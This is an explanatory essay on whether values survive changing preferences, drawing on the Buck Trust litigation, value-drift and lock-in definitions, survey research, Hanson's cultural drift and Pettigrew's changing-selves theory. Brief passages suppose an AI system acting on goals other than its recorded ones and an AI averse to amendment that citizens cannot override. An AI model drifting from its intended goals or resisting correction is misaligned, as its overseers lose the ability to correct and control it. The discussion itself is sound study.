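# Can values be preserved while preferences change?

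## What does it mean to keep a value while preferences change?

Value preservation is the attempt to maintain a standard of judgement over time, so that later people or machines still act on it. People's preferences change within a lifetime, between generations and with new technology. Some of these changes leave a person's deeper commitments alone and others replace them, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers have all tried to tell the two kinds apart. Charity lawyers face the same problem, since a donor's will leaves her purpose to strangers who can't ask her what she meant.

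### The Buck Trust

When Beryl Buck of Marin County, California, died in 1975, she left the residue of her estate for "providing care for the needy in Marin County" and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. The estate included oil shares, for which the tax authorities allowed a deduction of about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the oil company and the shares sold for $253 million, as Dale recounts in *The Buck Trust* (1987), a study of the litigation that followed.

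The San Francisco Foundation, a charity that served five Bay Area counties, was responsible for giving the money away. It now had roughly $30 million a year to spend in what was then the second-wealthiest county in the United States. In its own history, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the foundation acknowledges some questionable grants, including $20,000 for a swimming coach at a homeowners' association with a members-only pool. Martin Paley, its director at the time, recalled that the staff began to wonder whether Mrs Buck would have spent the money this way if she had been alive.

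In January 1984 the committee voted four to two, with one abstention, to open the fund to the other counties. Its rules required unanimity, so the Foundation went to court and invoked *cy pres* ("as near as possible"). This doctrine allows a court to redirect a charitable gift whose original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, provided the donor also had a more general charitable intention. The Foundation argued that spending all the money in Marin had become impracticable, given the size of the fund, the county's wealth and the greater need in neighboring counties.

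John Simon, a Yale law professor, called the size of her fortune a "posthumous surprise". He argued that most foundations keep some proportion between their money and the range of people they help, and that she might well have wanted to share an unexpected fortune with Marin's neighbours. John Elliott Cook, her lawyer and next-door neighbour, replied that she would have wanted all of it to go to Marin, whatever the sum. Cook was a party to the case and opposed the Foundation, but some evidence supported him. All five of the wills she signed between 1961 and 1973 contained the restriction. By his account, she also knew about the company's reserves and thought the shares were worth far more than their market price, which would make the fortune less of a surprise. In August 1986 Judge Homer Thompson ruled for Marin. The Foundation had already withdrawn its petition and resigned, and nobody appealed.

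Both sides claimed to be serving Mrs Buck. They disagreed about which part of her wish expressed what she cared about and which part was only her way of pursuing it in 1973.

### Preferences, values and means

A preference is a person's or agent's ranking of some options above others at a given time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists and psychologists now mostly treat preferences as psychological orderings, while philosophers still argue over whether the economists' concept is the everyday mental one or a separate theoretical one. Some utilitarians hold that only the satisfaction of individual preferences is good in itself. They will need a further reason to care about a value that has outlasted the preferences of the people who held it.

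From here on, "value" means a lasting standard by which an agent forms and judges its preferences. An agent holds a terminal value for its own sake and an instrumental value only because it serves another value.

A preference can change while the value behind it stays the same. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, an essay on whether human values are malleable, imagines someone who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box nearby because she believes it contains some. When she learns that the box is empty, she loses interest in it, because it was only a means to the chocolates, which she likes as much as before. In these terms, the Foundation treated the Marin restriction like the box, as a means that had suited a modest gift but no longer suited a huge one, while Cook treated it like the chocolates, as something to be valued for its own sake.

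Preferences can also change without any new facts, because tastes change. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson in which a speaker named Katja says that she enjoys broccoli and also likes eating foods she enjoys. She wouldn't mind if her tastes shifted to some other food, as long as she kept the underlying value of having food she likes. Her current tastes determine which foods satisfy that value, so it can survive any number of changes in her diet.

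Ammann accepts that deeper values change less often than shallow ones, but she rejects the claim that the deepest never change, because one can always invent a higher value to account for a change lower down. If Garry comes to love poetry, for example, one can say that he valued pleasure all along and has only found a new route to it. A theory that does this "explains too much", and knowing that "Garry seeks pleasure" doesn't help predict whether he will take up jazz next. Her objection bears on any claim that a value has survived. Such a claim has little content unless someone states the value narrowly enough that it could have failed to survive.

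### Three ways for a value to change

So some changes do affect the values themselves. Ammann sorts these changes into three kinds but doesn't claim that the kinds never overlap or that they cover every case.

*Replacement* happens when a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue. For example, Anna used to eat meat but becomes vegetarian because her values about the moral standing of animals change. If she had always objected to suffering and had only learned that farm animals suffer, her preference would have changed while her value stayed the same, as in the yellow box example.

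*Development* adds a value and removes none. Bob values courage and comes to value compassion as well. He still values courage, but he will probably rank his options differently, since he now has a reason to avoid brave acts that hurt someone. So adding a value can change a person's preferences even when they keep all their earlier values.

In *refinement*, a person adopts a more detailed or nuanced version of a value she already has. Clara once took honesty to mean never knowingly saying false things. She later came to think it also ruled out deceiving people by other means, such as a misleading silence.

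Ammann counts Clara's case as a genuine change, though one could say that Clara's value was always the wider one and that she has now understood it. By Ammann's test, a genuine change shows up in how a person reasons and behaves, and it could have gone another way. Clara's first idea of honesty didn't settle which way she would go. She might instead have come to care about whether people are honest from virtue or from duty, or decided that white lies are fine. Ammann makes the same argument about a child who hates all violence, who may grow up to be a pacifist or may conclude that only a strong state keeps the peace. The test's weakness is the qualifier "in the relevant sense", which Ammann attaches to "could have gone another way" and admits leaves a good deal unexplained. People who disagree about what was possible for Clara will also disagree about whether her value changed.

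Loyal successors refine any value they inherit, so it matters whether a refined value is still the same value. If refining a value always means losing the original, then nobody has ever kept a value for long in a changing world. It seems more useful to ask how closely the later value matches the earlier one (its fidelity), and in which respects.

### Four things that can survive or fail separately

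In the Buck case "the value" was really several things, and they had different fates.

The stored statement did best, as the wording of the will passed unchanged into an agreement between the trustees in July 1979, a preliminary court decree that December and a final decree in March 1980. Copying words is easy, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) that digital error correction could make copying mistakes extremely unlikely even over very long periods.

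A written record of a value may not motivate the people who are supposed to follow it. Ten days after the date of that agreement, a summer associate at the Foundation's law firm completed a memorandum on a possible petition to depart from the will. For the next four years the Foundation said publicly that it was committed to Mrs Buck's terms, while its committee privately discussed how long to wait before asking a court for release. The trustees had her words and a legal duty to follow them, but they did not share her attachment to one county. Finnveden and colleagues raise a similar worry that an AI system can hold a perfect record of its original goals and still come to act on different ones as it learns.

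Keeping a value also involves applying it to new cases. Even a perfectly loyal trustee could have been unsure what "care for the needy" required of a fund worth more than twenty times its valuation for tax purposes. Old texts are even harder to apply. Finnveden and colleagues observe that nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas raised by new technologies, because they did not record enough of their views. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a stronger claim about AI, which it calls the "extended frame problem", that any fixed encoding of values will fail to fit situations created by the system's own use. For example, once millions of people write with AI, whether a human wrote a given text becomes an ethical question, and a definition of honesty from before that time does not answer it. The example shows that fixed encodings can go out of date.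 It is harder to establish that all of them must, since one might store much more than a definition, perhaps even a whole mind that later people could consult.

The law gives trustees some guidance on this. In England and Wales, the *Charities Act 2011* requires a court or the Charity Commission, when it redirects a gift, to consider the spirit of the original gift, how close the new purposes are to the old ones, and the charity's need for purposes that suit present social and economic circumstances. The Act does not rank these considerations, and they can easily conflict.

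Precise preservation keeps a value in enough detail to settle nearly every case. Vague preservation keeps a value in general terms and leaves later agents to decide how to apply it. Mrs Buck's will was precise about where her money could go but vague about what it could buy.

The last factor is the influence of the people who hold the value. When Shell paid $3,665 a share, Mrs Buck's wishes gained far more power over the Bay Area, although nobody had changed their mind. Influence shifted again during the lawsuit, as the membership of the Foundation's committee turned over between the 1984 vote and the 1986 surrender. Paley thought this turnover mattered as much as anything else that happened. A new body, the Marin Community Foundation, took charge of the trust in January 1987 and gives its own account in *Our History*.

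Each of the four can fail while the others hold, and each leads to its own questions about the long run.

| What can survive | How it can fail alone | Questions that follow |
|---|---|---|
| The stored statement | The text disappears or picks up errors while people still care about the purpose | Could advanced AI hold one set of values fixed for millions of years? |
| Its power to motivate | People can recite the text but no longer act on it | Why would an agent protect its present goals, and when does it fail to? What happens when AI systems change the preferences they serve? |
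| Its application to new cases | Loyal followers cannot tell what the value requires | What happens to a value when its concepts no longer fit the world? Can reflection tell us what our values would say? Is a vague value easier to keep than a precise one? |
| Its holders' influence | Loyal followers know what the value requires and lack the power to do it | How much have human values changed, and what drives the change? What should institutions fix, and what should they leave open? |

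Whether a failure in any row is a loss depends on who is judging, and the earlier and later holders of a value may well disagree.

### Drift and lock-in

Value drift is a change in the values of an agent or society that the earlier agent or society would not endorse. Whether a change counts as drift depends on the earlier party's view, even if that view was wrong. If the younger Anna would have welcomed the arguments that made her a vegetarian, her values changed but did not drift. Influence drift occurs when different values come to shape the world because their holders gain or lose power, without any holder changing their mind. A committee can reverse its policy in this way because its members retire.

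Value lock-in is roughly the opposite condition, and writers have defined it in competing ways. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes existential catastrophe, the loss of humanity's long-term potential, as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", such as extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a permanent dystopia. Finnveden and colleagues quote his definition of lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change".

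Under Ord's definition, it can be unclear for whom change must be impossible. Suppose a government builds an AI system to enforce a constitution and designs it to be averse to amendments. The citizens cannot change the constitution. The system could, because nothing outside it would stop it, but it will never want to. Ord's definition requires us to decide whether that counts as an ability to change things. Finnveden and colleagues avoid his definition because such questions are often so hard to settle.

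By their own definition, a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. For *global value lock-in*, the feature is the values of the powerful. Before the event, powerful actors might adopt many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt one from outside it. To apply this to the constitution, one has to estimate how likely the values in force are to change, but not settle who is able to change them. The probability is the one that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations. The idea is clear enough, though no actual person could compute the probability.

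In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another philosopher, William MacAskill, calls this the best definition he knows. He thinks that in the central cases of lock-in, the people in power could change their views and alter society but won't. A definition based on whether escape is possible misses these cases. He also notes that lock-in in this sense does not require a frozen society. If either the United States or China became the dominant world power, its government might change a lot afterwards, yet its rise to dominance could still have settled much about the course of history.

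*Lock-in* is also used more narrowly. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), a modelling paper on people and AI systems that learn from each other, defines it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and tracks it by the loss of diversity in a group. Beliefs are not values, so a society could be permanently stuck with a false belief about what is in the yellow box and still value chocolates as before.

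The definition by uncertainty has problems too. MacAskill concedes that it has no sharp boundary, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant". Finnveden and colleagues point to a different problem. Their definition covers a ruler who rashly fixes his current best guess about the good society, but it also covers a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, even if it would still listen to a new argument.

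## How much have human values changed, and what drives the change?

Researchers have measured people's moral choices over days, their personal values over years, and the priorities of whole populations over about half a century. These studies differ in their questions and measures, so nobody can combine their results into a single rate of change, but they do give some idea of what tends to stay stable.

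### Two weeks of choosing between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't recognise them. About 1,400 people took part, and the results come from the 404 who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

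When people saw the same pair repeatedly, they departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Answering at random would give a rate of about 35%, so even the least consistent answers were well short of random.

Answers were steadiest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient and less steady when different facts favoured different patients. One would expect this pattern if people held their general standards firmly but were less sure how to apply them. For example, someone can keep caring about both dependants and years of life while changing her mind about how many extra years outweigh having a dependent child.

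Some of this was surely carelessness. To check for other causes, the team fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then checked how often a person's models from two sessions predicted the same choice for new pairs. These predictions matched less often as the gap between the sessions grew. Carelessness at a constant rate would not produce that decline, but the correlation was weak (−0.12), and people may also have grown bored. Many participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, which could reflect fatigue or the way people work out what they think. Keswani and colleagues accept that they can't distinguish between these explanations from choices alone.

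The difference matters to anyone who trains an AI system on people's choices. Models trained on each participant's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants who were unstable on both measures than for the most stable group. But the participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over a matter of days, so we can't infer from the study how much their views would change in ten years.

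### A decade of adult life

To study change over longer periods, researchers mostly rely on what people say they value. *The End of History Illusion* (2013), by the psychologists Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, reports studies of the personality, values and tastes of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the study of values, people rated how much ideals such as security and achievement mattered to them. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, while others predicted the ratings they would give in ten years.

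The psychologists compared how much 30-year-olds, for example, expected to change over the next decade with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing over the last one. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older reported. Younger adults reported more change than older adults, but older adults also underestimated how much they would change.

People may exaggerate how different they used to be. For personality, the psychologists could check their results against an American study that had tested the same people about ten years apart. But the result for values depends on memory, so it is better evidence that people expect too little change than of how much change occurs. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik cites the illusion as a reason to distrust the feeling that present values will last.

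Panel studies avoid relying on memory by questioning the same people repeatedly. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealand adults for three years and found that people largely kept their positions relative to one another. For example, those who cared most about tradition at the start still tended to care most at the end. Values can change a good deal while this ranking stays the same, as would happen if everyone became more traditional at the same pace.

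### Half a century of surveys

The longest comparable series on values across generations began in 1970. That year, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart had pollsters ask people in six Western European countries which two of four goals were most important for their country: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices, or protecting freedom of speech. He classed people who picked order and prices as materialists and those who picked the other two as postmaterialists.

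*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) reports that materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in 1970, but that the two groups were roughly equal by 2000. People born after the Second World War were much more postmaterialist than their elders and did not become materialists as they aged. Much of the shift therefore happened because younger people replaced older ones who died, which could have happened without any adult changing their mind.

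World Values Survey interviewers have asked people in around a hundred countries similar questions since 1981. Researchers in this tradition find that as countries grow richer and better educated, their people tend to give more weight to personal autonomy, equality and the environment. Differences between regions are more durable. Welzel (2021), in *Why the Future is Democratic*, found that the broad cultural zone a country belongs to explains about 70% of the variation in how democratic or autocratic countries are, and that this held steady through 120 years of political upheaval. That figure describes governments, though Welzel traces the variation to differences in what their citizens value.

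The wording of Inglehart's question strongly affected how many people counted as materialists. The question offers rising prices as an economic worry but does not mention jobs, so someone who feared unemployment in a year of low inflation might choose "more say in government" and look less materialist. In *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999) replaced prices with unemployment in survey experiments in Canada and Germany, and many more people came out as materialists.

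Rankings also don't show how strongly people hold a value. A generation that has never been hungry may rank food low because it has plenty, but would move it to the top in a famine. Its preferences about public policy would differ from its grandparents' even though both generations valued security equally. A survey can show that answers to a fixed question have changed, and whether they changed between generations or within them, but it can't easily show whether people's underlying standard changed or only their circumstances.

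How much human values seem to have changed depends on how broadly we describe them. Robin Hanson, in a talk summarised in the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, observed that people still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter, while laws and mission statements have changed a great deal. Tomasik points to moral principles that appear in nearly every culture, and suggests that they persist partly because human brains are alike and evolve slowly. Ammann's objection to theories that explain too much applies to such broad descriptions. "People value having enough to eat" has been true of every society, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how any of them treated women, slaves or strangers. Values on those questions have changed greatly, and earlier generations would have hated many of the changes. Tomasik notes that medieval peasants might have been horrified by modern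 attitudes to sex, religion and the equality of women.

### What pushes values around

New information is the simplest driver of change, though it mostly changes preferences and leaves values alone. The effect of prosperity is less obvious. Inglehart explained his results by proposing that people who grow up secure take security for granted and care more about other things. This fits what happened, but few people in 1950 could have predicted that steady wages would lead to environmentalism and sexual liberation.

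People also copy their values from those around them, especially from people with high status. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with Hanson, summarises the anthropologist Joe Henrich's view that humanity owes its success more to this copying than to individual intelligence. Governments can exploit the habit or override it. The essay quotes a professor of Catalan philology who accuses the French state of suppressing regional languages so thoroughly that many grandparents and grandchildren no longer share a language. As a result, according to the professor, none of the older culture reached the young.

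Technology can help some ways of life spread at the expense of others, regardless of what people think of them. Assadi's main example, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is the spread of farming. Farming produced more food from the same amount of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease, and the writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. He argues that no one at the time could have coordinated a decision on that scale, and he doubts that most people would have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life.

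Farming spread partly through selection among cultures, in which groups with some customs outlast or outgrow groups with others. This selection seems weaker today. Assadi thinks that many modern countries keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. He gives the example, which he admits is controversial, of regulating nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, which are more dangerous. Countries can keep such practices because they are far richer than bare survival requires, and because technology changes too fast for the customs that suit it to win out. He warns that both conditions may be temporary. Income per person can't grow forever on a fixed stock of resources, and if technology ever stops advancing, the customs that suit it will have time to spread.

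### Hanson's case that culture is drifting

Hanson thinks weak selection is itself the danger. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for the speed and the bends. For a culture, staying on the road means keeping customs that allow its society to last. This requires enough variety among cultures, and enough selection between them, to keep up with changes in the society's surroundings and random changes in the culture itself.

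He argues that these conditions held three hundred years ago, when the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. These cultures were reluctant to change, and the human population doubled only about every thousand years. War, famine and disease often threatened each culture, and neighbours soon replaced any that had become poorly adapted. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. States merged the peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, and a global elite culture has since absorbed most of those. Wealth and peace mean that cultures rarely die out, and people admire activists who push for large changes for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

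He exempts anything individuals can easily vary on their own. Businesses constantly try new methods and drop the ones that fail, so technology and commerce continue to improve. He worries about norms that nobody can change alone, such as those on marriage, work and raising children. Some of these may change at random. Others may move back towards the habits of foragers, with more leisure and promiscuity and less religion, self-control and fertility.

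Falling birth rates are his main evidence. If they continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, an ultra-Orthodox Jewish community, have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, a group would grow about a thousandfold in two centuries. He compares their rise to that of the Christians in the Roman Empire.

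The main objection to Hanson's argument is that it is unclear who would be worse off. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* says that selection is working as it should if a culture with few children gives way to one with many. The losses Hanson lists, such as a less liberal world and centuries of decline, are losses only to people who already value liberality and growth. In a comment under the post, evidently written by Hanson, he agrees that people in our culture have reason to protect it because they value what it contains, and says he takes the outside view to show them that it is under threat. He adds, in effect, that a Roman who loved Roman culture should have wanted to stop the Christians. His argument is then a warning to people with certain values that those values tend not to last, which is narrower than talk of a problem for "humanity" suggests.

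Even as a warning, Hanson's argument depends on some doubtful forecasts. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts much of the diagnosis but doubts that a smaller population must mean little innovation. Hanson relies on economic models, including one by Charles Jones, who wrote that his results "are not a forecast". The anthropologist Robert Boyd, whom the essay quotes, thinks universities and other specialised institutions have made progress less dependent on population size, and says he would worry more about a population of 100,000 than one of several billion. Hanson responds that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson also concedes that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing in place of the missing people, though he doubted that it would arrive in time. A commenter on the other post adds that the Amish may change as they multiply, and that liberal groups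 could split off from them.

Survey evidence gives another reason for caution, because Hanson's argument depends on most of the world's cultural variety having disappeared, yet the differences between cultural zones have been among the most durable findings in the field. He could answer that elites everywhere now resemble one another and that everyone else will follow. Birth rates have fallen in very different societies, which supports his claim about fertility, but his suggestions that drift also explains drug addiction, excessive regulation and overspending on medicine are much more speculative.

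### How influence can move while minds stay put

If the Amish did come to dominate the world, it could happen just because they grew faster than other groups, without anyone changing their mind. This is influence drift, and very small differences in growth rates can produce it.

Suppose one group holds 90% of the world's resources and a second group, with different values, holds 10%. Every member of both groups keeps their values for life and passes them on perfectly. The second group's resources grow 1% a year faster than the first's, perhaps because its members save more. The first group begins with nine times as much, so the shares become equal when 1.01 multiplied by itself *t* times reaches nine:

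1.01^*t* = 9, so *t* = ln 9 / ln 1.01 ≈ 221 years

After a century the second group holds about 23% of the total. Its share reaches half after about 220 years, and after about 440 years the two groups have swapped their original shares. If the gap were 3% a year, the shares would be equal in about 74 years. If it were 0.1%, that would take about 2,200 years. Someone who observed only how the world used its resources would conclude that its values had been transformed.

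The first group could lose most of its influence even if its education and loyalty never failed. To keep its share, it would have to grow as fast as the other group, and saving more might mean giving up some of what it cares about.

### Could machine labour hold the shares steady?

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI might slow this kind of change. He begins with a model he calls naive, in which whoever controls resources today controls what those resources produce tomorrow. People whose values favour investing over spending now gradually acquire almost everything. After that, each group's share stays the same, and a windfall of 1% of the world's resources would give its recipients control of about 1% for a very long time.

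The real world is very different from this, and Christiano thinks the main reason is that the most valuable resource is people, whom nobody can fully control. If 1% of this generation holds a certain set of values, the share of the next generation that holds them may be quite different. Owning 1% of the world's capital brings in only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to workers as wages. Governments may tax or confiscate much of that income. Owners also die, and like Mrs Buck, they struggle to find managers who want exactly what they wanted.

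Machine labour could close each of these leaks. If cheap machines did nearly all the work and pushed human wages below what people need to live on, the owner of 1% of the capital would own about 1% of the machines and collect 1% of what labour earns. Owners could eventually give new machines their own values, which parents can't do with children. A machine manager could share its predecessor's aims exactly, and copies of it could stay in charge indefinitely. If machines also won political representation, those that shared the owner's values would have votes in proportion to their numbers, and Christiano sees no particular reason why redistribution would then work against those values. He doesn't endorse this outcome, and he calls the conclusion plausible but far from certain.

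Tomasik objects first that investors don't all get the same returns. Some will invest in the next Google and others in the next Pets.com, an online shop that failed in the dot-com crash. Even if all owners could buy a slice of the whole market, some would prefer to gamble, and a few of those would win. Christiano accepted a similar point from another commenter and said that his argument implied only that shares would be "static in expectation". This is a large concession, because a group's values can disappear even if its expected share stays the same. Suppose a group starts with a 10% share and has a one-in-ten chance of ending up with everything, and otherwise ends up with nothing. Its expected share is still 10%, but its values will probably disappear.

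Christiano suggested that a shock that ruined half of all owners at random would leave each owner's expected share unchanged. Tomasik replied that wars are not random, because people with similar values tend to live near one another and lose together. Germany's losses in the Second World War came partly from the Nazi regime's values, which made other countries determined to defeat it. States also ally against whichever power looks likely to dominate, so having a large share can itself lead to a loss of influence. Christiano agreed that if everyone else tried to eliminate a particular value, the model would fail, with or without machine intelligence.

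The model also assumes that property rights will last. Almost every political order that once seemed secure has fallen, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union, and Tomasik sees no reason to expect machines to end revolutions. If law collapsed, commercial AI development might slow, but military AI development could continue or even speed up.

Hanson raises a similar doubt about AI. In a 2018 essay that Tomasik quotes, he grants that engineers might build competitive AI systems that keep their values in small, well-protected modules with many backup copies. Each system's values might then change much less than a person's do. But he expects the values of the whole population of systems to keep drifting, because some systems would gain influence and others would lose it.

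These objections don't refute all of Christiano's case. If the competing values stay fixed, a value with a larger share today still has better prospects, even though nobody can predict the outcome. Tomasik accepts this, but he is more troubled by the possibility that the values themselves will mutate, because today's share may then be a poor guide to the future of anything people now care about.

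### When would values stop affecting who wins?

Values affect competition because some values help people gain resources. People who enjoy work will probably outcompete people who prefer leisure. But someone who prefers leisure and is patient enough could work as hard as anyone, build up the same fortune and enjoy it later. If everyone did this, what people ultimately wanted would affect how they spent their resources but not how well they competed for them.

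Competitors would need more than patience to preserve their values. Each would have to be able to pass its values to its successors, or to copies of itself, without using extra time or resources. Otherwise those who care little about their successors' values have an advantage, since they can expand quickly and try out new designs without checking them first. Rivals would also have to refrain from attacking others because of their values. Finally, it would have to become safe at some point to stop competing. Otherwise someone who loves leisure but postpones her holiday to keep her position can never take it without losing ground to those who keep working.

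Assadi describes an extreme version of this problem. If civilisations spread through the universe without coordinating, those that spend resources on anything besides making more of themselves may gradually lose out to those that don't. A value could then survive only if its holders kept putting off the thing they valued.

Assadi identifies three ways to stop competition from deciding the outcome. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Without one, states or other powerful groups could coordinate well enough to achieve the same thing. Failing that, defence might become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. He finds it hard to see how people could choose their future if all three were missing, so the chance that competition decides is at least the chance that all three fail. He offers no figures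 of his own, but someone who gave each an even chance, assuming the earlier ones had failed, would put the minimum at one in eight.

Competition may change what people or machines want before anyone stops it. A world government formed afterward could choose its future freely, but it would choose by values that competition had already shaped.

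## When preferences change, by whose standard is the change a loss?

People whose values took shape in a long competition might be happy with them, even if their ancestors would have been appalled. Value drift is always a loss by the earlier party's standard, but whether anyone else should accept that standard is a separate question. Philosophers have mostly studied that question within a single life, where the earlier and later parties are the same person.

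### A promise against one's older self

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document.

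People usually think that whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, but there are exceptions. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can keep refusing however much he begs, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. But in Parfit's example, the husband is thinking clearly and his wife knows it. Parfit argues that she can still feel that she must keep her promise if she thinks the man who asked for it no longer exists.

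This depends on Parfit's view of what makes someone the same person over time. He thinks what matters is how strongly memories, intentions and character traits connect the parts of a life, and these connections come in degrees. Historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval periods without supposing that some hidden fact fixes the moment one nation replaced another. The wife might likewise divide her husband's life between a young idealist and the cynical man who came after him, and remain loyal to the idealist.

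Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) quotes a 1984 version of the story in which the young man tells his wife to regard the older man as "his corrupted later self". That is only the young man's verdict, and the older man could reply that he has grown up. Dividing the life in two explains how the wife could still owe something to the young man, but it doesn't show that his ideals were better. It may even weaken the young man's position, because if the two are like different people, he gave away an estate that only the older man would ever have owned.

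### Judging by present values

The young man judged by the values he had at the time, and it is hard to see what other values he could have used. A review of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in The New York Review of Books describes a "present-aim theory", on which it is rational to do whatever best achieves one's current aims, rather than aims one may have later.

Someone who accepts this theory needn't try to stay the same. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and doesn't value frivolity at all. But Giang would like to be a bit more like his friend Gail, who values both. If he spends more time with her and his values shift, he will have acted on a wish he already had.

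The difficulty is that a person's present values change over time. When the older husband asks for his land back, his present values favour keeping it. Under this theory, the young man should therefore restrict what his later self can do, and the older man should undo the restriction if he can, but the theory gives no way to decide which of them is right. It also protects bad values, since a cruel man with no wish to change would have to count becoming kind as a loss.

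### Judging by the values one will have

One could instead defer to whoever will live with the result. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who has offers to become a police officer or a conservation officer. With her current values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But psychologists have found that police training changes people's values, and she expects it would make her value conformity more. She would then be slightly happier as a police officer than she would be as a conservation officer with her current values. If only her future satisfaction counts, she should join the police.

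This makes values too easy to abandon. Suppose an activist rates life in her oppressive society at 2, and life in the slightly fairer society she could help create at 4. If she gave up and accepted the oppression, she would come to rate her current society at 9. If only future ratings count, she should give up. Pettigrew calls such conclusions unpalatable in many cases and "monstrous" in others.

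People also defer to their future selves when they tell themselves "I'll be glad I did it". In Pettigrew's example, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, the risk will be gone. She would love the child she conceived now and be glad she hadn't had a different one. Her gladness can't justify conceiving now, because she would be just as glad about the child she had by waiting.

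Regret can mislead in the same way. Pettigrew imagines a restaurant with two set menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and ends with the chocolate. If you order the first menu, you will wish you had chocolate instead, but you will still have ordered the better dinner, because you will love the sorbet and would have hated the chocolate on the second menu.

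### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew himself proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self decides on behalf of the whole group. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short summary of the view, he says his current self holds this power only for now and will pass it on to the next. To choose well, the present self estimates how highly each self would rate each outcome, takes a weighted average of those ratings, and picks the option with the highest score. If the outcomes are uncertain, it uses its own probabilities.

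Take a woman who is deciding whether to emigrate. She currently rates staying at 8 and moving at 5. If she stays, she will later rate her life there at 6. If she moves, her values will adapt, and she will rate her new life at 9. Let *w* be the weight on her present self and 1 − *w* the weight on whichever later self comes to exist, leaving her past selves aside:

staying: 8*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + 2*w*

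moving: 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*

Staying scores higher if 6 + 2*w* is greater than 9 − 4*w*, which is true only when *w* is more than one half. At exactly one half, both options score 7. With a weight of 0.7 on her present self she should stay, by 7.4 to 6.2, and with a weight of 0.3 she should move, by 7.8 to 6.6. The method doesn't depend on whether the emigrant would be glad she hadn't stayed, so it avoids the mistake in Deborah's reasoning.

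The method assumes that a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another. If moving abroad simply made the woman rate things more generously, so that her 9 meant only what a 7 means today, she should stay whenever *w* is above one quarter. The method therefore needs some way to put different selves' ratings on a common scale, and Pettigrew spends a chapter on how to do this.

The weights matter just as much. Equal weights don't fully solve the activist's problem, though they seem fair. If her past, present and future selves count equally, giving up scores (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3, which is still higher than the 4 for fighting on. Pettigrew therefore thinks it reasonable, though not compulsory, to give more weight to the selves one is more closely connected to. The connection might consist of shared memories and beliefs, which usually fade with time, or of similar values.

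The emigrant's choice can depend on how much weight she gives her later self. Suppose she first gives that self a weight of 0.6 whether she moves or stays. Moving then scores 7.4 and staying scores 6.8. But she realizes that her values would end up much further from her current ones if she moved, so she cuts the weight of the self who moves to 0.4. That lowers the score for moving to 6.6, and she stays.

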